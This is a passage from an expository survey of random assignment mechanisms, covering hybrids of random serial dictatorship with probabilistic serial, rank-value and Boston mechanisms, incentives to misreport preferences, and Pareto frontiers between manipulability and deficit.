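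A hybrid with a degree of 0.75 gives people considerably better incentives than pure PS. If there are four objects and people's values are uniformly distributed, as in the previous section's example, the share of people who satisfy the restriction at r is r³. The hybrid therefore guarantees that honesty is optimal for 42% of people, compared with 12.5% under PS. In return, the designer gives up nearly 70% of PS's efficiency gain over RSD.

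The computed results also show that the first improvements in efficiency weaken incentives the most. With four agents, lowering the required degree from 1 to 0.95 raises the limit on PS by 8 percentage points, but lowering it from 0.55 to 0.5 raises the limit by 12. With three agents, by contrast, each additional 10 percentage points of PS lowers the degree by 0.025 until the hybrid reaches pure PS. In a slightly larger market, a designer who wants a degree very close to 1 should therefore expect only a small gain in efficiency.

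### More copies of each object

Mennle and Seuken also computed the largest mixing factor for three types of object with two, three and four copies of each (6, 9 and 12 agents respectively). The hybrid could contain more PS when there were more copies.

The degree of strategy-proofness of PS tends to 1 as the number of copies grows, so PS alone eventually meets any required degree below 1, and a hybrid becomes unnecessary.

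RSD and PS also give almost the same probabilities in such markets, so the choice of β matters less. Hybrids are most useful when there are few copies of each object, because the two mechanisms can then differ substantially in efficiency and incentives.

### The limits of computation

Unfortunately, the markets where hybrids are most useful are also the hardest to compute. If BETAMAX uses no shortcuts, the number of cases it checks grows in proportion to

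$$n\,m\,(m!)^{n+1}$$

for n agents and m objects, and it also has to compute the RSD and PS tables. Computing RSD's probabilities can itself be hard, even though running RSD is easy. For mechanisms that do not depend on the names of agents or objects, fixing one agent's ranking and ignoring the order of the others reduces the work considerably, but not enough for large markets.

| Agents and objects | Profiles to check | Lies at each profile |
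|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 | 5 |
| 4 | 2,600 | 23 |
| 5 | about 9.1 million | 119 |
| 6 | about 1.6 trillion | 719 |

Whether the full algorithm is feasible depends more on the number of different objects than on the number of people. With 100 agents and three object types with equal numbers of copies, there are about 92 million profiles. But a housing office with ten different flats and ten applicants could not feasibly run the full algorithm.

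One shortcut is to check only swaps of neighbouring objects in an agent's ranking. Mennle and Seuken showed that if no such swap benefits agents who satisfy the restriction at r, the mechanism has a degree of at least r². To guarantee a degree of 0.81, the designer could therefore look for the largest β at which no swap benefits agents who satisfy the restriction at 0.9. With six objects, this means checking 5 lies at each profile instead of 719, but there are still 1.6 trillion profiles. The resulting β guarantees the target degree but may be smaller than necessary.

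Mennle and Seuken expect that faster algorithms exist for particular mechanisms and that someone could derive limits for PS mathematically. Without such results, a designer of a larger market can check a sample of profiles and lies. This can show that a proposed β is too high but cannot prove that it is low enough, because an unchecked profile could violate the requirement.

### Using a hybrid in practice

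A mixing factor that works in one market may not work in another. With three agents, β = 0.4 gives a degree of 0.9, but the profile above shows that with four agents it gives at most 0.78. A university that assigns a different number of rooms each year would have to recompute β every time or choose one low enough for every market size it expects.

The procedure is also harder to explain than RSD alone. Participants must understand that the organiser will draw one of two rules after they submit their rankings, and that one of them uses probabilities from an eating procedure. Someone who gets a bad room may ask why the organiser used the rule that gave it to them. The organiser could instead publish the combined table and run a single lottery from it, but this requires computing RSD's probabilities.

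A hybrid also gives up obvious strategy-proofness. PS needs everyone's full ranking in advance, so people cannot choose in turn as they can under RSD. They must rely on the organiser's advice about when honesty is optimal, and those whose values violate the restriction at r may have a reason to lie.

### Possible improvements

Mennle and Seuken chose RSD as the strategy-proof component because it was the only known mechanism that was strategy-proof, ex-post efficient and anonymous. Later counterexamples by Erdil and by Basteck and Ehlers provide alternatives. In the version with four agents and five objects, each probability under the new mechanism differs from its value under RSD by less than 1/576. A swap that changes an agent's lottery under RSD changes some probability by at least 1/24, so these differences are too small to cancel that change. PS is therefore weakly less varying than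 the new mechanism too, and a designer could use the new mechanism instead of RSD in a hybrid, though the improvement would be as tiny as it is without mixing.

A bigger gain would require a better way of combining incentives and efficiency. Averaging two existing mechanisms is only one way to compromise, and the proof does not show that it gives the most efficiency possible at a given degree of strategy-proofness. Mennle and Seuken later studied optimal trade-offs between the two, and hybrids are again central in that work.

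## Aiming at the rank distribution: rank-efficient and Boston mechanisms

PS removes only the inefficiencies that agents could trade away without harming anyone. Officials often also care about how many people get their first or second choice, and many would move one person from a first choice to a second if this moved several others up. Rank efficiency describes this aim, and rank value (RV) mechanisms are designed to achieve it.

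### Officials who count first choices

Featherstone saw this at two organisations that he and the economist Alvin Roth advised. Harvard Business School used RSD to assign first-year students to projects abroad. Administrators noticed how many students had been assigned to an unpopular country they had ranked last, and wanted to swap them with students who minded it less. They reluctantly gave up the idea because it would have broken the school's promise that students could safely rank honestly.

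Teach for America, which places mostly new graduates as teachers in struggling schools, did make such swaps. A computer proposed a first assignment of teachers to regions, and staff then spent about a week in a conference room looking for cycles of swaps that would improve the rank distribution. Almost all the cycles they carried out left some teachers worse off. The organisation made these swaps because candidates learned of their admission and their region at the same time, and were more likely to accept a region near the top of their list.

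Featherstone and Roth wrote a linear program to imitate the staff's decisions, mainly to test whether they understood how the staff decided. The program did in 30 seconds what had taken two person-weeks. Teach for America adopted it in spring 2011, although they had warned that applicants might manipulate it.

### Finding a rank-efficient assignment

An RV mechanism attaches a score to each rank, with $v_1 > v_2 > \dots > v_n$, and chooses the table of probabilities with the highest total score:

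$$\max_p \; \sum_{i}\sum_{j} v_{\text{rank}_i(j)}\; p_{ij} \quad\text{with every row and column of } p \text{ summing to one and every } p_{ij}\ge 0 .$$

Here $\text{rank}_i(j)$ is the place of object $j$ in agent $i$'s ranking. Any table is a weighted average of definite assignments, and its total score is the same weighted average of their scores. So some definite assignment reaches the maximum score, and the organiser needs a lottery only to break ties. Drawing uniformly from all the definite assignments with the maximum score ensures equal treatment of equals.

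The outcome is rank-efficient for the same reason that stochastic dominance implies higher expected utility. If $N_k$ is the expected number of agents who receive one of their top $k$ objects, the total score equals

$$n\,v_n + \sum_{k=1}^{n-1}(v_k - v_{k+1})\,N_k .$$

A better rank has a higher score, so an assignment always has a lower total than one whose rank distribution dominates its own. Featherstone also proved the converse, that every rank-efficient assignment maximises the total for some list of scores.

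In the earlier profile, X ranks the objects a, b, c; Y ranks them b, a, c; and Z ranks them a, c, b. No agent ranks c first, so at most two agents can get their first choice. Assigning a to X, b to Y and c to Z gives X and Y their first choices and Z its second. No other assignment does as well, so RV chooses this one whatever the scores.

| Mechanism | Expected first choices | Expected first or second choices |
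|---|---|---|
| PS | 1.75 | 2.5 |
| RSD | 1.83 | 2.5 |
| Adaptive Boston | 2 | 2.5 |
| RV | 2 | 3 |

The PS and RSD assignments are both ordinally efficient here, but RV's rank distribution dominates theirs, so neither is rank-efficient. PS, the only one of the four mechanisms that is envy-free in general, has the worst rank distribution here.

A designer could defend an assignment with a poor rank distribution by giving some agents more weight than others. In the five-agent example from the first section, a large enough weight on agent 1 would justify giving agent 1 object *a* and everyone else their second choice. But Featherstone found ordinally efficient assignments, including one produced by PS, that do not maximise the weighted total under any weights if all agents share one list of scores.

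### Who pays for the better distribution

RV's improvement at this profile makes Z worse off. Z has a 1/2 chance of its favourite, a, under the other three mechanisms, but no chance under RV. This is because Z is the only agent who doesn't rank c last, so it loses the least by receiving c.

Z would prefer X's lottery, which gives object a with certainty, whatever Z's utilities are. RV therefore violates even weak envy-freeness. Featherstone used a similar example to prove that every rank-efficient mechanism does. The outcome also violates the equal-division lower bound, because a uniform lottery would give Z a 1/3 chance of getting a.

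Featherstone traced the conflict to two ideas of equal treatment. RV counts everyone's first choice equally, while Hylland and Zeckhauser's market can give everyone an equal budget. With the same budget as X, Z could buy as much of object a as X does, so the organiser would have to give X a larger budget to reproduce RV's outcome.

### How the scores decide close cases

Several rank distributions can be undominated, and the choice among them then depends on the scores. Mennle and Seuken give an example in which agent 1 ranks the objects a, b, c, while agents 2 and 3 rank them c, a, b.

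| Agent 1 gets | Agents 2 and 3 get | First, second and third choices | Total with scores 10, 6, 0 | Total with scores 10, 4, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | c and b | 2, 0, 1 | 20 | 20 |
| b | c and a | 1, 2, 0 | 22 | 18 |
| c | a and b | 0, 1, 2 | 6 | 4 |

With scores of 10, 6 and 0, agent 1 gets b, although it is the only agent who ranks a first. With scores of 10, 4 and 0, it gets a. Both outcomes are rank-efficient. The designer has to decide whether sparing one agent its third choice is worth giving another its second choice instead of its first. It is worth it if $v_2$ is more than halfway from $v_3$ to $v_1$.

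Evenly spaced scores, such as 10, 5 and 0, produce a tie here. Using them is equivalent to minimising the average rank, where a first choice counts as 1, a second as 2 and so on. Economists call this version of RV the *rank-minimising mechanism*, and most later work on incentives is about this version.

A designer can also base the scores on data. Teach for America considered estimating how likely candidates are to accept their first choice, second choice and so on. If the scores equal these probabilities, RV maximises the expected number of acceptances. The scores can also equal the average utility of each rank, but RV then maximises total expected utility only if the designer has no reason to think that, for example, a second choice is worth more to one agent than to another.

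### How much lower the average rank can be

Nikzad (2022), in *Rank-optimal assignments in uniform markets*, compared RSD's average rank with the lowest that any assignment could achieve. In a *uniform market*, each agent's ranking is drawn independently, with all orders equally likely. If there is one copy of each object and as many objects as agents, RSD's average rank grows roughly like the natural logarithm of the number of agents, as Donald Knuth showed in 1996, while the lowest possible average rank stays below a constant.

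Knuth's result is easy to derive. When $r$ of the $n$ objects are left, the best of them has an expected rank of $(n+1)/(r+1)$ for the agent whose turn it is. Averaging over all turns gives

$$\frac{n+1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n}\frac{1}{r+1}.$$

| Agents and objects | Average rank under RSD | Lowest possible average rank in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.2 | under 1.83 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 1.83 |
| 10,000 | 8.8 | 1.83 |

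Nikzad proved a looser bound of about 7.75 for large markets. A proof can't simply give everyone one of their top $k$ objects for some fixed $k$, because a particular object is in nobody's top $k$ with probability of about $e^{-k}$. In a large market, some objects are therefore always left over unless $k$ grows like $\ln n$.

Nikzad therefore adds links from the objects' side too. Each agent is linked to its top three objects, and each object to the three or more agents who rank it highest among those who place it below third. With high probability, these links contain a complete assignment. The bound comes from going down the agents' lists one place at a time, starting at fourth place. In a large market, the probability that at least one agent has a given object in a particular place is about $1-1/e$. Finding one such agent takes an average of $1/(1-1/e)\approx 1.58$ places, so finding three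 takes at most about 4.75 on average. Adding the first three places gives 7.75.

With $c$ copies of each of $m$ objects, the gap between RSD and the best average rank persists as long as $c$ grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of agents. Nikzad showed that RSD's average rank is then at least $(\ln m - 1)/c$. But if the objects outnumber the agents by a fixed percentage, RSD's average rank also stays bounded, because even the last agents to choose still have many objects to choose from.

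A worse average rank may not mean much lower welfare, either. Someone who gets their seventh choice of 1,000 flats may be almost as happy as with their first. Nikzad cites a 2018 theorem by Yeon-Koo Che and Olivier Tercieux that if agents' values for objects are independent draws from one bounded distribution, all efficient assignments yield nearly the same total utility in large markets. The logarithmic gap matters when moving one place down the list lowers utility about as much in a large market as in a small one.

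### Why honesty fails under every rank-efficient mechanism

Featherstone proved that no rank-efficient mechanism is even weakly strategy-proof. His theorem, unlike Bogomolnaia and Moulin's, doesn't assume equal treatment of equals. His proof uses four agents, but the result can be proved with three, using a profile that Mennle and Seuken use for a related purpose.

Agents 1 and 2 rank the objects a, b, c, and agent 3 ranks them c, a, b.

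1. A rank-efficient mechanism must give c to agent 3. Agents 1 and 2 then share a and b, which makes two first choices and one second choice. Every other assignment has a dominated rank distribution.
2. Since b goes to agent 1 or agent 2, at least one of them has a positive chance of it. Suppose it is agent 1.
3. Agent 1 now reports a, c, b. The only way to get two first choices and one second choice is to give a to agent 1, b to agent 2 and c to agent 3. Every other assignment again has a dominated rank distribution, so agent 1 gets a for certain.

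By lying, agent 1 gets its favourite object for certain instead of a lottery that sometimes yields b, so it gains whatever its utilities are. If agent 2 is the one with a chance of b, it can lie in the same way. The proof extends to larger markets if we add agents who each rank a new object first and have everyone else rank these objects last.

Agent 1 gains by exaggerating its dislike of b. Some agent must receive b, and when agent 1 claims that b is its last choice, giving b to agent 1 worsens the reported rank distribution more than giving it to another agent would.

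A fixed serial dictatorship is strategy-proof and ordinally efficient, so it must fail rank efficiency at some preference profile. With the order 2, 1, 3, it fails at the profile created by agent 1's lie. Agent 2 takes a, agent 1 takes c, and agent 3 is left with b, its last choice. Agent 1 takes c regardless of how this affects agent 3. A rank-efficient mechanism has to prevent this, so its assignment of a must depend on agent 1's reported ranking of c.

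Adding copies of each object doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. Suppose there are $k$ copies of each object, $2k$ agents who rank them a, b, c, and $k$ agents who rank them c, a, b. If the mechanism treats equals equally, an honest agent in the first group gets a or b with probability 1/2 each. If it reports a, c, b instead, it gets a for certain, however large $k$ is. Under PS, by contrast, the degree of strategy-proofness tends to 1 as the number of copies grows. Nikzad proved that with four or more types of object, the rank-minimising mechanism cannot be strategy-proof for any number of copies.

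*Stepwise ordinal efficiency for the random assignment problem* (Ramezanian and Feizi, 2021) studies an efficiency requirement that also favours agents who rank an object highly. The requirement implies ordinal efficiency but is incompatible with rank efficiency. A modified eating procedure satisfies it, but no mechanism combines it with weak strategy-proofness and a strong form of equal treatment of equals.

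### When participants know little about each other

To benefit from exaggerating, agent 1 has to know which object nobody wants. Teach for America gave a similar reason for not worrying about manipulation. Its applicants apply only once, live far apart and know little about which regions are popular.

Featherstone turned this into a theorem. An agent's beliefs are *symmetric* if swapping any two objects in everyone else's rankings gives rankings the agent considers equally likely. An agent with symmetric beliefs who must rank every object does best by ranking them truthfully.

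- Suppose the agent prefers x to y but exchanges them in its report. Every situation it may face has an equally likely twin in which the others have exchanged x and y too. The lie therefore gives the agent the same lottery as the truth, except that the chances of x and y have changed places.
- Exchanging x and y lowers the score of every assignment that gives the agent x, raises the score of every assignment that gives it y, and affects no others. So x cannot become more likely. Since the lie's chance of x equals the truth's chance of y, the honest agent is at least as likely to get x as y, and lying merely shifts probability from x to y.

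The same reasoning covers every other lie, because the agent can undo it one exchange at a time.

Suppose agent 1 ranks the objects a, b, c. With probability $q$, the other two agents' rankings are a, b, c and c, a, b. With probability $1-q$, they are a, c, b and b, a, c. A rank-efficient mechanism that treats equals equally gives agent 1 the following average lottery over a, b and c.

| Agent 1's report | If q = 0.5 | If q = 0.9 |
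|---|---|---|
| a, b, c (true) | (0.75, 0.25, 0) | (0.55, 0.45, 0) |
| a, c, b (false) | (0.75, 0, 0.25) | (0.95, 0, 0.05) |

At q = 0.5, agent 1's beliefs about b and c are symmetric, and the lottery from reporting truthfully dominates the one from lying. At q = 0.9, agent 1 is fairly sure that b is the unpopular object. If c is worth nothing to agent 1, it gains by lying if b is worth less than 89% as much as a.

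Nikzad proved that truthful reporting is an equilibrium of the rank-minimising mechanism in uniform markets, where the average rank also stays bounded. If everyone else reports truthfully, an agent's lottery from truthful reporting, averaged over the others' possible rankings, dominates the lottery from any misreport. He left open whether any rank-minimising mechanism has this property when agents' rankings are correlated.

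Real applicants usually agree to some extent about which schools or regions are good. Symmetry may still hold approximately within a group of similar objects, as Featherstone points out, and an agent with such beliefs has no reason to reorder that group. But rank efficiency implies ordinal efficiency, so the earlier theorem on ordinal Bayesian incentive compatibility applies here too. With four or more agents and equal treatment of equals, some small change in beliefs will always remove the incentive to be honest.

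### Whether people would notice a profitable lie

*Non-Obvious Manipulability of the Rank-Minimizing Mechanism* (Troyan, 2022) defends the mechanism without assuming anything about participants' beliefs. A group of parents might not understand the procedure but know, from records of what families reported and received, the best and worst results that each report can lead to. They would not know when each result occurs. A lie is an *obvious manipulation* if its best possible result is better than the best possible result of reporting truthfully, or if its worst is better than the truthful report's worst.

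Troyan proved that the rank-minimising mechanism has no obvious manipulations. The proof is short when there is one copy of each object and as many objects as agents.

- **Best case.** An honest agent gets its favourite if the others all have different favourites. No lie can improve on that.
- **Worst case.** If everyone submits the same ranking, every assignment has the same average rank, so an honest agent may get its last choice. If the agent lies, the others may all submit the same false ranking, and the agent may again get its true last choice.

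When there are more places than agents, an honest agent always gets one of its top k choices, where k is the smallest number of choices that together have enough places for every agent. Otherwise, one of those choices would have a free place, and the agent would prefer it to what it got. Lying cannot guarantee the agent anything better.

The result treats every rank-minimising assignment as a possible outcome, so it relies on participants being unable to predict how the organiser breaks ties. Troyan contrasts the mechanism with the Boston mechanism, which is obviously manipulable when schools have fixed priorities. A student with top priority at their second-choice school can secure a place there by listing it first, but might get into neither school by ranking them truthfully.

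However, avoiding obvious manipulations is a weak guarantee in a lottery, because the test covers only the best and worst cases, not their probabilities. In the three-agent proof, if the mechanism treats agents 1 and 2 equally, lying raises agent 1's chance of its favourite from 1/2 to 1 but leaves the best and worst cases unchanged. Naive Boston also avoids obvious manipulations when a random order replaces the priorities and there is one copy of each object, since an agent may come last in the order and find only its true last choice left, whatever it reports. Yet its degree of strategy-proofness is zero with four or more agents and objects.

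### People who can refuse what they get

These defences assume that participants accept whatever they receive. *Strategic Analysis of Fair Rank-Minimizing Mechanisms with Agent Refusal Option* (Okumura, 2024) studies participants who may refuse their assignment and take an outside option, such as a private school. Okumura cites a report that about 10% of students withdrew from New York City's public high school placement.

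If participants cannot refuse their assignments, no lie dominates the truth under a rank-minimising mechanism that treats equals equally, because for any lie there is some situation in which it does no better than the truth. If they can refuse, falsely ranking the outside option last can dominate telling the truth.

Suppose schools a and b have one place each. Agent 1 ranks a first, its outside option second and b last. Agents 2 and 3 rank a first, b second and their outside options last.

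- **If agent 1 is honest**, the lowest possible sum of ranks is 5. The mechanism reaches it by giving agent 1 its outside option and the two school places to the others. Giving a to agent 1 would raise the sum to 6.
- **If agent 1 lists a, b and then the outside option**, all three rankings are identical, and each agent has a 1/3 chance of each result. When agent 1 gets b, it refuses and takes its outside option, so it has gained a 1/3 chance of a at no risk.

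The lie also wastes places, because whenever agent 1 refuses b, that place stays empty even though agent 2 or 3 gets the outside option and prefers b.

In the example, the outside option counts according to its place on the agent's list. The organiser could instead always count it as the worst possible rank, but this creates a different problem. Suppose two agents compete for schools a and b, and both prefer a to b and b to the outside option. If both are honest, each has a 1/2 chance of a. If one claims to accept only a, it gets a for certain, because leaving it without a school would count as the worst possible rank. Featherstone showed that with symmetric beliefs, counting the outside option by its place on the list gives agents a reason to lengthen their lists, while counting it as the worst rank gives them a reason to shorten them.

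Okumura proposes a modified mechanism under which no lie dominates the truth, even when agents can refuse their assignments. However, agents may gain under it by listing only some of the objects they find acceptable. Okumura also reports that researchers have found ways to manipulate rank-minimising mechanisms even without refusals. In 2025, Bando and colleagues published an efficient algorithm that finds profitable lies for pessimistic agents, so the difficulty of finding such lies may not protect the mechanism for long.

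### Mixing RSD with RV

A designer cannot improve the rank distribution by adding a small share of RV to RSD and still keep nearly all of RSD's incentives. RV is not upper invariant, so it fails the conditions for hybrids from the previous section. In the three-agent proof, agent 1 changes its chance of getting a by swapping b and c, which it ranks below a.

If RV breaks ties uniformly, agent 1's lotteries over a, b and c at that profile are as follows.

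| | True report (a, b, c) | False report (a, c, b) |
|---|---|---|
| RSD | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) |
| RV | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |

Let β be the share of RV, and let a be worth 1 and c nothing. The lie pays if b is worth less than

$$\frac{3\beta}{1+2\beta}.$$

With a 1% share of RV, this is about 3% of the value of a. Mennle and Seuken conclude that the hybrid's degree of strategy-proofness is zero, as in the MIT housing example.

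With some scores, even agents who value b highly gain from lying. In the example with scores of 10, 6 and 0, agent 1 is certain to get b under RV if it reports truthfully and a if it swaps b and c. The swap has no effect under RSD, as the previous section showed for this profile. Agent 1 therefore gains from the lie under any mixture of RSD and RV that gives RV some weight, whatever its utilities.

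### Mixing RSD with naive Boston

Naive Boston is upper invariant, but it isn't weakly less varying than RSD, so a swap can change an agent's lottery under naive Boston without changing it under RSD. Mennle and Seuken show this with six agents. Agents 1 and 2 rank the objects a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other four rank them c, b, f, d, a, e. Agent 1 considers swapping c and d in its report.

| Agent 1's lottery | a | b | c | d | e | f |
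|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSD, either report | 1/2 | 1/10 | 0 | 7/30 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Naive Boston, true report | 1/2 | 1/10 | 0 | 7/30 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Naive Boston, c and d swapped | 1/2 | 1/10 | 0 | 2/5 | 0 | 0 |

Under naive Boston, agent 2 gets a instead of agent 1 with probability 1/2, and one of the last four agents takes c in round one. Everyone without an object applies for b in round two. If agent 1 gets neither a nor b and has reported truthfully, it applies for c in round three, although c is already taken. It applies for d only in round four, competing with the one remaining member of the other group, and may end up with e. If agent 1 has instead swapped c and d in its report, it applies for d in round three while its rivals apply for f, and it gets d for certain.

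Under RSD, the swap makes no difference. The last four agents take b only after c has gone, so c is never available when agent 1 gets past b on its list. In a hybrid with a share β of naive Boston, the lie turns a β/6 chance of e into a chance of d, which agent 1 prefers whatever its utilities, so the degree of strategy-proofness is zero for every positive β.

### Mixing RSD with adaptive Boston

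Adaptive Boston avoids this problem because agents skip objects that are already taken. If an agent swaps two neighbouring objects, x and y, in its report, the swap matters only if the agent reaches a round where both are still available and every object it prefers to them is taken. By then, the swap can't change its chances of getting those preferred objects, so the mechanism is upper invariant.

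Adaptive Boston is also weakly less varying than RSD. Suppose the agent reaches such a round, and consider an RSD order in which everyone who received an object in an earlier round chooses before the agent, in the order of those rounds. Each of them takes the same object as under adaptive Boston, because it was their favorite of the objects left, so the agent faces the same choice between x and y. RSD uses this order with positive probability, so the swap changes the agent's lottery under RSD too.

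Mennle and Seuken computed that with four agents and four objects, a hybrid with a degree of 0.75 can contain at most about 17% of adaptive Boston, compared with over 30% of PS. The 17% limit comes from the case where all four agents rank the objects a, b, c, d, and agent 1 falsely claims to prefer b to a.

| Agent 1's lottery over a, b, c, d | True report | False report |
|---|---|---|
| RSD | (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4) | (0, 1/2, 1/4, 1/4) |
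| Adaptive Boston | (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |

If b is worth r times as much as a, and c and d are worth almost nothing, honesty is best as long as

$$\beta \;\le\; \frac{1-r}{2r}.$$

At r = 0.75 the limit is 1/6, or about 17%. It reaches 100% at r = 1/3, which is the degree of adaptive Boston on its own.

The table summarises the four pairs. Whenever the second mechanism's outcome dominates RSD's in the sense given, the hybrid's does too.

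| RSD mixed with | What improves | Upper invariant | Weakly less varying than RSD | Positive degree for small shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS | Each agent's lottery | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RV | Rank distribution | No | No | No |
| Naive Boston | Rank distribution | Yes | No | No |
| Adaptive Boston | Rank distribution, with rare exceptions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The exceptions are profiles at which RSD has the better rank distribution. Mennle and Seuken report that such profiles are very rare and that the probability of encountering one goes to zero as markets grow. At many other profiles, neither mechanism's rank distribution dominates the other's.

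Even where adaptive Boston is better than RSD, giving it a 17% weight in the hybrid changes little. If a fourth agent who ranks a new object d first joins X, Y and Z, and the other three rank d last, the expected number of first choices is 2.83 under RSD, 2.86 under the hybrid and 3 under adaptive Boston.

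## Finding the best possible trade-off: the Pareto frontier and welfare bounds

Hybrids of known mechanisms may not be the best compromise available. *The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms* (Mennle and Seuken, 2015) shows how to find the best trade-off that any mechanism can offer. The method covers voting as well as assignment, and it uses approximate strategy-proofness instead of the degree of strategy-proofness.

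### Manipulability and deficit

The *manipulability* of a mechanism is the smallest ε for which it is ε-approximately strategy-proof. This is the largest expected gain that any agent can get from any lie at any profile, when utilities are between 0 and 1. A gain of 1 would mean that an agent gets their first choice for certain instead of their last.

Infinitely many utility functions fit a ranking, but a finite test is enough. Let $F_k$ be an agent's chance of one of its true top $k$ objects when it is honest, and $G_k$ its chance when it lies. By the expected utility formula from the first section, its gain from lying is

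$$\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}(u_k-u_{k+1})\,(G_k-F_k).$$

The gaps between utilities are positive and add up to at most 1, so the gain never exceeds the largest $G_k-F_k$ (or zero, if none is positive). An agent who values its top $k$ objects at almost 1 and the rest at almost 0 gains almost exactly $G_k-F_k$. Manipulability is therefore the largest increase, over all $k$, that a lie can produce in an agent's chance of getting one of its true top $k$ objects. In the three-agent example for PS, agent 1's lie raises its chance of getting one of its top two objects by 1/12, from 3/4 to 5/6, and no lie under PS with three agents produces a larger increase.

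The *deficit* measures how far a mechanism falls short of a chosen goal. At each profile, the designer gives every deterministic assignment a value between 0 and 1, and a lottery's value is the probability-weighted average of the values of the assignments it may produce. The deficit at a profile is the highest possible value minus the value of the mechanism's lottery, and the mechanism's deficit is the largest deficit at any profile. A designer who knows how likely each profile is can use the expected deficit instead.

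The total score that an RV mechanism maximises fits this definition, but ordinal efficiency does not, because the definition requires the value of a lottery to be an average of the values of its assignments. In the standard four-agent example, a coin toss between two efficient assignments was ordinally inefficient, and averaging their values cannot capture that inefficiency.

Suppose three agents share three objects, and the goal is a high average score, where a first choice scores 1, a second 1/2 and a third 0. If RV uses those scores and breaks ties uniformly, checking all preference profiles gives these figures.

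| Mechanism | Manipulability | Deficit |
|---|---|---|
| RSD | 0 | 1/9 |
| PS | 1/12 | at least 1/8 |
| RV | 1/2 | 0 |

The deficits of RSD and PS come from the profile with X, Y and Z, where the average score is 5/6 under RV, 13/18 under RSD and 17/24 under PS. PS is worse than RSD on both measures, so a designer with this goal should not use PS when there are three agents.

### Searching by linear programming

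For a given ε, a linear program finds the mechanism with the least deficit. Its unknowns are the probabilities of every definite assignment at every profile, plus one number $d$ for the deficit. It minimises $d$ subject to three kinds of constraint:

- At each profile, the probabilities are non-negative and sum to one.
- No lie raises an agent's chance of one of its true top $k$ objects by more than ε.
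- At each profile, the lottery's value is at most $d$ below the best possible value.

The designer can add other requirements. Setting the probability of every inefficient assignment to zero, for example, guarantees ex-post efficiency.

The main obstacle is the size of the linear program. With four agents, there are 24 assignments and 331,776 preference profiles, so the program has almost 8 million unknowns before the designer exploits any symmetry. *Deep Learning for Two-Sided Matching* (2021) uses a neural network to search for mechanisms in a related problem, where both sides have preferences. It uses randomised mechanisms because their probabilities can change smoothly, which lets the network adjust them step by step. Such a search can find good mechanisms in larger markets, but unlike a solved linear program, it does not prove that nothing better exists.

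### The shape of the frontier

Plotting the least deficit against ε gives the *Pareto frontier*. A mechanism on the frontier cannot have a lower deficit without being more manipulable. Mennle and Seuken proved that the frontier consists of straight segments. The designer needs to solve for optimal mechanisms only at the finitely many values of ε where the segments meet. Between two neighbouring values, the optimal mechanisms are exactly the hybrids of the optimal mechanisms at those two values.

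The segments are straight because ε enters the linear program only as a bound in some of the constraints. As ε rises, the solution moves in a straight line while the same constraints are binding, and the set of binding constraints changes at only finitely many points. To find these points, the algorithm extends two known segments until they cross, solves the program there, and checks whether the frontier bends. It needs to solve the program about four times for each bend, plus a few times to find the first.

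The frontier is also convex, so the first small increase in manipulability reduces the deficit the most. If the frontier bulged upwards anywhere, a hybrid of two mechanisms on either side of the bulge would lie below it.

This is compatible with the earlier finding that, with four agents, the first share of PS added to RSD weakens incentives the most, because the two statements use different scales. In the four-agent profile behind that finding, the lie raises agent 1's chance of getting one of its top two objects by β/4 under the hybrid, so every extra 10% of PS adds 0.025 to the possible gain, but the degree drops quickly at first and then more slowly.

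Requiring equal treatment does not worsen this frontier, provided the goal does not favour particular agents. Any mechanism can be made to treat agents equally by assigning them to its roles at random, which raises neither its manipulability nor its deficit. This is consistent with Bogomolnaia and Moulin's theorem, where dropping equal treatment makes strategy-proofness and ordinal efficiency compatible, because the deficit cannot measure ordinal efficiency.

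### Two worked examples from voting

Mennle and Seuken's theorem applies to random assignment, but they worked out their examples for voting, with three voters and three alternatives.

In one example with three voters, the goal is to choose an alternative that as many voters as possible rank first. The frontier is a straight line between random dictatorship and uniform plurality, and every hybrid of these two mechanisms is optimal. Random dictatorship picks a voter at random and chooses that voter's favourite. It is strategy-proof, and its deficit is 1/9. If two voters want a and one wants b, choosing a satisfies 2/3 of them, while random dictatorship satisfies 5/9 on average. Uniform plurality chooses the alternative with the most first places and breaks ties at random. Its manipulability is 1/3. When all three favourites differ, a voter who falsely ranks their second choice first makes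 it win outright, and so avoids a 1/3 chance of their last choice.

In the other example, the goal is to choose an alternative that the fewest voters rank last. Mennle and Seuken found that the frontier for this goal bends twice.

| ε | Least possible deficit | Deficit removed per unit of ε since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/9 | |
| 1/21 | 10/63 | 1.33 |
| 1/12 | 5/36 | 0.56 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 0.33 |

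At the strategy-proof end of the frontier, the mechanism holds a majority vote between two alternatives drawn at random. At the other end, the mechanism chooses uniformly among the alternatives with the fewest last places. A hybrid that uses the second mechanism with probability 1/6 has a manipulability of at most 1/12 and a deficit of 5/27, or about 0.185, while the best mechanism at ε = 1/12 has a deficit of 0.139. Mixing familiar mechanisms can therefore miss much of the available improvement. The two mechanisms at the bends of the frontier have no simple description.

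Mennle and Seuken computed frontiers for both goals with up to 18 voters. As the number of voters grew, the frontiers moved closer to the ideal point, where a mechanism is strategy-proof and fully achieves the goal. Mennle and Seuken conjecture that, with many voters, a mechanism can be almost strategy-proof and almost achieve the goal.

### Two measures, two verdicts on hybrids

Mixing RSD with RV gives a degree of strategy-proofness of zero, however small the share of RV, because RV is not upper invariant. Manipulability gives a different verdict. Suppose φ is strategy-proof and ψ has manipulability ε. At any profile, an agent's gain from a lie under the β-hybrid is

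$$(1-\beta)\times(\text{gain under }\varphi)+\beta\times(\text{gain under }\psi)\;\le\;0+\beta\varepsilon .$$

The hybrid's manipulability is therefore at most βε. The argument needs none of the conditions on ψ that a positive degree requires.

The bound can be exact. In the earlier example with scores of 10, 6 and 0, agent 1's lie gets it object a instead of object b under RV and changes nothing under RSD. With a 1% share of RV, the lie raises agent 1's chance of getting object a by exactly 0.01.

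| Mechanism for three agents | Degree of strategy-proofness | Manipulability |
|---|---|---|
| RSD | 1 | 0 |
| PS | 3/4 | 1/12 |
| Adaptive Boston | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 99% RSD and 1% RV (scores 10, 6, 0) | 0 | 1/100 |

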